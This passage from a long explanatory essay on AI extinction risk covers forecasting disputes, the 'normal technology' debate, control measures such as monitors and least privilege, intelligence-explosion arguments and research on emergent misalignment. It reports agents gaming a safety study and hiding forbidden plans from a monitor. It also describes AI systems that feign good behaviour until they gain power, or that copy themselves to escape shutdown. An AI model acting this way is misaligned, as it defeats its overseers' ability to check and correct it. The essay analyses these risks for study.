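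If these were forecasts of rain on each day, a dry month would favour the optimist by about 21 to 1. With one observation a year, about 230 years of survival would favour him by only 10 to 1. Extinction would be strong evidence for the pessimist, but nobody would be alive to use it.

Neither side can therefore claim much from human survival so far. It is very weak evidence against a decade-old warning, unless the warning gave a high probability for a date that has passed. Williams's 70% within three years is much easier to test. If three years passed with no regulation or slowdown and everyone was still alive, the evidence would favour a forecaster who had said 1% over Williams by more than 3 to 1.

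### How the tournament's forecasters have done so far

The tournament also included short-range questions so the organisers could see whether more accurate forecasters were more worried. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The four questions are related, so the misses may reflect a single mistake about the speed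 of progress. That mistake is still important because the 2026 panel thought faster progress would mean more danger.

But it accounts for only a small part of the disagreement about extinction. When the institute asked the 2026 panel to assume rapid progress, both experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their estimates of an AI catastrophe. If the tournament's superforecasters did the same, their 0.38% would become about 0.8%, still well below the experts' 3%. The larger disagreement is about what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them, and a mathematics medal provides little evidence on either question.

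Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individuals in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, which is a reason to prefer a group's figure to one person's. But Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object that combining forecasts can't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

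The correlations between accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if people trusted either group, it should be the forecasting experts. These results don't support trusting them over the worried experts, or the reverse. With only 38 questions, many of them about things like the price of hydrogen, a modest link between accuracy and worry could easily have gone unnoticed.

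### When the size of the number matters

Refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. A government that spends nothing on preventing a disaster behaves as if the chance of preventing it were too small to be worth the money, whether or not anyone writes the chance down. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also argues that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. (She worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and disclosed it.)

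Verbal estimates are no more precise than numerical ones. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% of the 103 researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. One of them may have meant 5% and another 60%. Numbers can also mislead. Lina Khan, then the head of the American consumer-protection agency, once called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that figure about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

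A vague probability estimate can be good enough to justify a cheap precaution. A research programme might cost $1 billion and remove one-hundredth of whatever extinction risk there is. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% risk means 800 million expected deaths, so the programme would save 8 million lives on average, at $125 each. At a risk of 0.4% it would save 320,000, at about $3,100 each. Both forecasters should pay for it even if they still disagree about the risk. At one in a million it would save 80 lives at $12.5 million each, and a government might well find a better use for the money. A wide range of estimates can therefore justify the precaution, but only if the range doesn't extend almost to zero.

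When a precaution creates dangers of its own, the decision to take it can depend on the probability of extinction, which nobody knows well enough to settle the choice. For example, a long halt to AI development might halve the risk of extinction but add one percentage point to the risk of an equally bad catastrophe, perhaps because less careful developers carried on in secret. If the original risk is 10%, the halt removes five points and adds one, so people are much safer. If it is 0.4%, the halt removes only 0.2 points and adds one, so they are in more danger. The halt lowers the total risk only if the original risk is above 2%, and the tournament's experts and superforecasters gave estimates on opposite sides of that threshold.

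Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also write that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also do some good if the risk is high. The objection is sound, since the one percentage point in the example of the halt is no easier to test than Hubinger's 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject has a similar weakness, because a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

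Another reader raised a problem that particularly affects low estimates. Astronomers can work out the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody does anything, then estimate how much a plan to deflect it would help. A p(doom) usually has no such baseline, because it already includes the forecaster's guess about how people will respond. Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If that expectation keeps a forecaster's estimate low, a government can't cite the estimate as a reason to do without the rules.

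## Will change come slowly enough for people to correct mistakes?

Forecasters who expect small disasters to lead to protective rules assume that the rules will come in time. If dangerous AI abilities arrive over decades, governments can learn from accidents, as they did with steamboats and aeroplanes, but people may get no second chance to write the rules if those abilities arrive within months.

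Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of p(doom) figures, make the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and they expect it to transform society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They present this as a worldview and the median outcome they expect, not a certainty, and they exclude military AI.

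### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention from three later processes, which can stay slow even when invention is very fast. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which can require new laws and new ways of organising work.

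For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Building a reliable product also takes time when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because developers couldn't put unsafe cars on the road to collect data faster. In medicine, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

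Even a free product that anyone can open in a browser spreads slowly if people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The technology publisher O'Reilly gives the later example of ChatGPT's reasoning models. Sam Altman said that 7% of paying users and fewer than 1% of free users had been using them on a given day.

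These are good reasons to expect slow economic change, but most apply to careful users. A criminal who wants AI to write malicious code doesn't have to redesign a factory or satisfy a regulator, so misuse could spread faster than useful applications.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" confuses the debate, because what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, which comes from knowledge and tools. A more capable AI system is dangerous only if it also gains power. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly assume it will, and try to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

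They also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people using AI. Chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it recommends. They attribute this to speed, and think few important tasks are like chess. Where people do need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers use narrow automation for the fast parts and keep control of the rest.

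The comparison with people who use AI assumes that the AI is helping them. If an AI system had a goal its developers didn't intend, another copy that they used to check its work might have the same goal. People would then have less help than they thought when they most needed it. Keeping power away from AI systems is still a sensible aim, whether or not "superintelligence" is a coherent idea.

### Ordinary means of control

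Narayanan and Kapoor favour the many arrangements that fall between having a person approve everything an AI system does and trusting the system's own training to keep it safe. Engineers already use most of these arrangements for other machines. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both extremes as the main safeguard. Constant approval, they argue, either becomes a formality or loses out to cheaper and less safe methods.

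Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring software can alert a person when the system behaves unusually. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a set limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading under rules adopted after the sudden crash of 2010. Under the principle of least privilege, from computer security, a system gets only the access it needs for its task, so an agent that handles invoices might be able to read them but not pay them. Designers can also make actions reversible, or have simpler and more reliable AI systems monitor the more capable ones.

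Several of these measures work even if no one knows what goals a system has. An agent that can't make payments can't empty a bank account, whatever its goals are. This is an advantage over any plan that depends on training the right goals into a model.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to filter out badly behaved systems. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will destroy the world by taking instructions too literally, but it doesn't address a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an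 engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect lies. Their argument depends on those methods keeping up with more capable systems, which is uncertain.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, trying to keep it in a few hands would do more harm than good. They call such efforts "nonproliferation", which includes export controls, licences to build powerful models, and bans on releasing models openly. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce these limits. Concentration also creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, one computer worm could infect a huge number of machines because so many ran Microsoft Windows.

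Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand a shock and keep working. They would put most defences at the targets of attacks rather than inside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish advertising from fraud, but email filters and secure browsers can still stop the fraud. Similarly, checks on who buys dangerous biological materials work whether or not AI helped the buyer.

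Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. Three would help however AI develops: strengthening democratic institutions, building technical expertise in government, and direct measures such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection. The fourth, which includes open models and competing regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course.

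That advice works badly for open models. Nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it, so a government that changed its mind could restrict only later models. The policies in the other three groups don't have this problem. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% has as much reason to want these policies as someone who puts it near zero.

### What would prove them wrong?

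Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions in their essay that events could refute. They expect AI to keep spreading slowly in tasks where errors do serious harm, more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, and automation of AI research to rise gradually rather than in one sudden jump. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

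The prediction about forecasting will be easy to check. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public but not yet as well as superforecasters, and its trend line puts them level with superforecasters in 2027. The prediction about persuasion is harder to test. An AI system that won debates or raised money for charity wouldn't refute it, because listeners lose nothing by changing an opinion and people often give to charity willingly. A fair test would require persuading people to do something that harmed them, which researchers can't ethically attempt.

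According to a participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The test is useful, although people could argue for a long time about what counts as general.

### The checkpoints argument

Slow change is valuable because it gives people chances to step in, like the checkpoints Richards and colleagues described in Noema. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote, more simply, that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

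Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with five checkpoints: building a superintelligence, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down. People have a chance to intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well.

Four of these checkpoints come after someone has built a superintelligence, and Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in them. Such a system could hack into a weapons facility without permission. It could store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would do enormous damage. Most of these claims again depend on how superintelligence is defined, but the point about entanglement applies to any system that hospitals and banks depend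 on.

They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it depends on people recognising a dangerous system before they finish it and then cooperating not to build it. Recognising the danger is hard because models have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict, and tools for examining a network's workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Cooperation is no easier, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

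An opportunity to intervene helps only if people see the warning sign, understand it, and act before the next stage arrives. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, writes that technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulators impose order, as American meatpacking and coal mining did. Regulators in those industries could take years because the danger stayed roughly the same while they worked.

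Suppose a government needs two years to notice a dangerous ability, agree on what it means and pass a law. If the stages of AI progress are five years apart, it has three years to spare. If progress becomes ten times faster, the stages are six months apart, and the government is still responding to the first when the fourth arrives, so having separate stages would do little to help it correct mistakes.

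### Could AI research speed itself up?

In September 2026, 22 researchers argued in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) that progress might accelerate in this way. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an event that would compress years of AI progress into months or less. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Those who work for companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

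AI progress could speed up through a feedback loop. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI. If AI systems could do that work, a company could run many copies in parallel, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers. They would build better AI systems, which would be even better at research. I. J. Good described the basic idea in the 1960s, but the September paper could add evidence that companies had begun to automate the work.

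InfoCom reports that Hinton and the other signatories name three things that could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion: limits on computer hardware, research tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance takes more effort. They also call its effects on the wider world uncertain, partly because new technologies need supply chains that take time to build, according to MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026).

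In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues against predictions of explosive growth. He says that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. For instance, keeping up the steady improvement of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, however fast the other steps become. He thinks anyone who predicts explosive growth needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

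Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. Going from thousands of researchers to millions would be a thousandfold increase, far larger than the 18-fold increase that kept chips improving. Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to overcome, because a million copied artificial researchers would still have to share the chips they need to train new models.

### How much does intelligence speed up discovery?

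Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, put the idea of a slow step into a simulation. An artificial researcher searches for useful ideas among many useless ones and has to test each idea it picks. Its intelligence, β, is the chance that it goes straight to the best useful idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a share *r* of the ideas are useful. The chance that any given pick is useful is

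β + (1 − β)r.

If one idea in ten is useful, a brilliant researcher with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the brilliant one is nearly five times as fast. This advantage grows as useful ideas become rarer, but it can never exceed a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). The time each test takes then determines how long the whole search lasts. When tests took 100 times as long, as they might in a laboratory rather than on a computer, even a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

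Waiting for permission also reduced the advantage of intelligence. In the simulated digital world, the brilliant researcher was 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one when both could work freely, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required permission. A clever system spends little time on bad ideas, so waiting takes up a larger share of its time.

The ceiling of nine follows from the assumptions of Luuk's model, in which intelligence affects only which idea a researcher tests next. A real system might also invent cheaper tests or run a thousand at once. But the basic point holds for anything that needs slow physical experiments, such as testing a drug or developing a new weapon. Luuk concedes that the protection is weaker for purely digital work. AI research is largely digital, so the simulation is less reassuring about an intelligence explosion than about what a superintelligence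 could do in the physical world soon afterwards.

### What the 2026 measurements show

AI capability is growing much faster than adoption. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says task lengths now double roughly every four months. At that rate, they would quadruple in the eight months it took adoption to rise four percentage points.

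Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since their argument allows invention to be fast, but so would their opponents. The two sides disagree about whether fast invention can become dangerous without wide adoption, so the figures on AI research itself are more informative.

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. AI wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic accepted in May 2026, up from under 10% at the start of 2025, according to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on the September paper. The signatories thought that within two years AI could do most research projects that now take months.

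All of the laboratories' figures are self-reported. Anthropic noted when it published the index that it had used its own models to rate how much of the research the models had led. The companies may be honest, but they decide what counts as research and as high-level supervision, and outsiders can't yet check.

AI can also take on more of the work without speeding up research much. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and about 92% to do a year's research in a month. This fits Anthropic's finding that there has been no sustained doubling of the pace. An explosion therefore depends on AI automating the last and hardest tasks, so the figures so far are compatible with both sides. AI's share could pass 90% soon, or it could stall well below that because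 choosing what to study is harder to automate than writing code.

### What the two camps agree on

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, by Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project. The group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, says the two sides disagree most about self-improvement. The group expects AI to start repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable as a result that Narayanan and Kapoor's list of things AI can't do will no longer matter. If the group is right, evidence about how electricity spread is irrelevant. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will improve itself this way, so the group can't refute them without separate support for that prediction.

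In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It began at a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet and would soon match or beat experts on most existing tests. They also agreed that it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029.

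Much of the agreement rests on a distinction between present AI and what Kapoor and colleagues call strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology before strong AGI, and both accept that things would not be normal at all if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

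The signatories also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed letting current systems control data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They all considered a secret intelligence explosion dangerous and potentially catastrophic. This is a significant concession for Narayanan and Kapoor, although they still expect a shortage of real-world data to hold back self-improvement. They are quoted in a footnote as saying that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

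Narayanan's position has since become easier to test. In a passage quoted by O'Reilly, he had said that he didn't expect self-improvement to be an exception to the usual patterns of adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, he said that the normal-technology framework was correct unless and until there was a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still said that he wasn't losing sleep over it.

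### A system still inside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's risks come mainly from its deployment rather than its development, so the speed of progress in methods isn't directly relevant. That is reasonable for a medical tool, which can't harm patients until a hospital uses it, but much less so for an AI system that does research for the company that built it. The company can put a new model to work on the day training ends, without finding customers, redesigning a factory or waiting for a regulator. The model may have access to the company's code and computers, and to the training of its successor. Slow adoption by other firms offers no protection inside the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, when no customer had deployed them.

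Slow adoption would still limit what an escaped system could do, because most of the obstacles to extinction that the RAND team described would remain. But hospitals, water companies and local governments are slow to adopt new defences for the same reasons they are slow to adopt anything else. Resilience depends on defenders getting good tools early, and the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor collected suggests that many won't.

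Outsiders may also be unable to see the stages that the checkpoints argument relies on. A fully automated economy would be hard to miss, but a company could automate most of its research without the public noticing. The September paper therefore recommends that governments place auditors inside the leading companies and require those companies to report how much of their research is automated, how fast they are progressing and when they use AI for high-stakes research decisions, according to InfoCom. The joint statement also calls for independent audits and openness about safety measures. People who expect an explosion and people who doubt it can both support these measures, because the reports would show who was right.

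Auditors would help people see and understand a warning sign, but someone would still have to act on it. The September paper proposes limits on how fast capabilities may grow and a power to halt dangerous experiments, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor distrust restrictions on development. If the share of automated research rose from 26% to 90% in a year, their advice to be ready to change course would apply, but a government that did not already have the legal power to slow a laboratory down might not have time to create it.

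## Do AI systems do only what people build and tell them to do?

Many critics of the extinction predictions believe something close to the view that AI systems do only what people build and tell them to do. If that were true, auditors inside AI laboratories would have much less to look for. The weakest form of the view, that every AI action traces back to human choices, is almost undeniable, because people collect the data, write the training code and pay for the chips. Its defenders usually also conclude that a machine has no aims of its own, so the danger can only come from its makers and users.

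The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li created ImageNet, a collection of 15 million labelled pictures that helped start the present AI boom. In 2024 she told Frueh, in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, that tools have no values apart from human ones. She said that nobody talks about the future of electricity or steam, and that AI's future is really humanity's. When she feels low about it, the reason is people's irresponsibility, their distortion of what the technology is, and the unfair influence of power and money. She still held this view in an interview published in October 2026, 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声*, where she called AI a means to a good society.

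Li presents this as a reason developers and governments have a duty to look after AI, not as reassurance. She wants public bodies to test AI much as they test medicines. She said she doesn't know exactly how ibuprofen works but trusts it because researchers have studied and assessed it. AI is more like a medicine than a tool such as a hammer, because a chemist who makes a new drug on purpose still needs trials to discover its side effects.

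Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, goes further than Li. He wrote Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which proposed replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the doomsday argument. In it he argues that typing a request to a chatbot is a form of programming, the latest step in a long move from machine code towards ordinary language. When he asks his self-driving Tesla to take him to the grocery store, the software fills in what he left out and drives to his usual supermarket. He thinks a superintelligence would just wait for input, and that if it could improve itself, it would only get better at the goals people had given it. He calls anything else it might do a "bug".

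In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan tells Mounk that AI systems are products. He compares them to a toy that a child could choke on. The maker may not have realised the danger, but nobody thinks the toy meant any harm. He promises to object whenever Mounk describes AI systems as having intentions. He still takes the risks of these products seriously. In Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but not bite, but says this comparison doesn't apply to agents.

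If every departure from what people intended counts as a "bug", no behaviour could be evidence against Kaplan's claim that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. Even a system that copied itself to foreign servers and locked its developers out would count as having a serious bug. Kaplan may be right to use the word, but calling such behaviour a bug doesn't help anyone predict how often it will occur or how much damage it could do.

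Kaplan is right that words like "want" can mislead, but Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking requires only a system that makes and carries out plans, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. Some other sceptics accept this. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but adds that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

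### Is technology neutral?

Philosophers were debating this question long before chatbots existed. Joseph Pitt defends the view that technology is neutral. He argues that values belong to people, and that anyone who claims to find a value in a bridge or a gun is really pointing to a decision by someone who designed or used it.

Langdon Winner took the other side in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* His best-known example is a set of low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches, which were supposedly meant to keep out buses and the poor people who rode in them. Historians have since questioned the story, and it is a weak objection to Pitt anyway, because the bad intention was the planner's. Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is a stronger one. Researchers at the University of California developed it to make picking cheaper. Only large farms could afford it,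 and most of the state's tomato growers went out of business, though Winner didn't think anyone had plotted this.

Pitt could reply that people made every decision in the story, and Winner wouldn't deny it. But nobody had set out to harm the small growers, so protecting them would have required examining the machine, its price, and the kind of farm that suited it. A trained AI model is harder to examine in this way, because even its makers don't know all of its properties when they finish building it.

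### Writing a rule and training a model

A programmer can write a rule that makes a cash machine refuse any withdrawal larger than the customer's balance. The rule covers customers she has never heard of, and if the machine pays out too much, she can look for the faulty line of code.

A trained model has no such line, because developers shape it through data and rewards. In the podcast interview that 凤凰网 published, Li compared training to showing a child five pictures of cats. The aim is for the child to recognise cats she meets later, not to memorise those five. Researchers call this generalisation, and Li describes it as the whole goal of machine learning. Because a model generalises, it can surprise the people who trained it. The examples they chose don't alone determine how it will handle new cases, so developers have to run the model and see.

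Kaplan thinks modern AI is easier to understand than older software because users can click on a chatbot's "thinking" and read how it interprets their instructions. Reading this reasoning does help, and researchers rely on it. But Lynch, Hughes and colleagues treat it cautiously in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), because what a model writes may not faithfully reflect why it acts.

Causing something is different from controlling it, though the two are easily confused. A driver who falls asleep started the engine and chose the road, but he isn't controlling the car. A Los Angeles Times column claims that the AI systems blamed for running wild are still under their handlers' control, but says in the same sentence that the handlers have "taken their eyes off the ball".

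### The case that training gives people control

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a much better argument for human direction in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. They argued that parents and teachers can only reward or punish a child's behaviour, while developers can read and change any connection in a model. Developers can also copy the model, test it in as many invented situations as they like, and start again with a copy that remembers none of the tests. Belrose and Pope also expected models to learn human values fairly early in training, because human writing is full of moral judgements.

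These are real advantages that nobody has ever had over another person. But developers can read a number in a network without knowing what it does, and they have to notice a fault before they can train it away. In 2023 Belrose and Pope argued mainly from how training works, and a direct test followed three years later.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents as safety researchers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, and were given ten known faults to correct in small open models. The faults included deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score on three to five public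 tests, and tried again.

Chen and colleagues tried to make the scores hard to fake. The agents never saw the test questions. The overall score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the test results together and takes a root, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For each fault, they also held back one test that the agents didn't know existed.

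The agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The improvements carried over to the hidden tests and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of its safety training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after its full training, scores 72%.

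The agents also did better than 28 experienced human researchers, but the conditions favored the agents. The people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with an average of 20% for the human proposals, but it also says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

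The study shows that people can change a model's behaviour with few resources once they can name a fault and measure it. This supports Belrose and Pope, and it is evidence against the view that training can't affect tendencies like deception at all. But the agents could work on these faults only because other researchers had already discovered them and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach could fail on faults too new or too rare to have a test. They also didn't check whether the improvements last when a developer later trains the model heavily for other tasks.

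Some safety research also has no metric to optimize. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents given such work could produce convincing results with errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then release an unsafe model, believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing faults that a test can measure, so their success is weak evidence that agents can do research that has no such test.

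Even in the best evidence that people can direct AI, the agents didn't always follow their instructions. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated a test, or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a reported result. The agents' written reasoning helped reveal the cheating, and in it one agent called resubmission "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but says this might not be true of future models.

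### How bad code led to bad advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a much odder way for human direction to fail. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that they found it by accident. They took language models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them (trained the finished models a little further on a narrow task) on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and malicious answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

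The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in programming, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained the models on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. Because the educational examples also contained security flaws, the flaws alone can't explain the change. The models seem to have generalised from what the examples implied about an assistant that would give someone dangerous code without warning them.

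In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for an explanation inside the models. They compared the models before and after fine-tuning using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into patterns that people can often recognise. They found several patterns that they describe as misaligned personas. One of these, a toxic persona, controlled the effect most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it.

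Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where the personas came from in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening individual patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and doing the reverse brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web pages from an open collection of training text for matches to those patterns, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. People wrote all of those stories, but none of the writers was telling an AI system how to behave.

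This explanation isn't settled. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of the safety training a model has already received. That can't fully explain it, because Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in models that had never had safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the question open. It also reports that results can shift substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate a malicious model from one that has got worse at everything. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour varied a good deal from question to question. These are reasons to be suspicious of any single percentage for "how misaligned" a model has become.

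Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by fine-tuning an affected model on just a few hundred harmless examples. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how it would score afterwards, so developers may one day be able to spot the problem before fine-tuning causes it.

Kaplan would presumably call emergent misalignment a bug, and in a sense it is. But programmers normally look for a bug in the part of the program that misbehaves, and here training on coding exercises made the model nasty in conversation. Someone who checked only whether the model wrote the kind of code they had asked for would have found nothing wrong.

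### Blackmail against instructions

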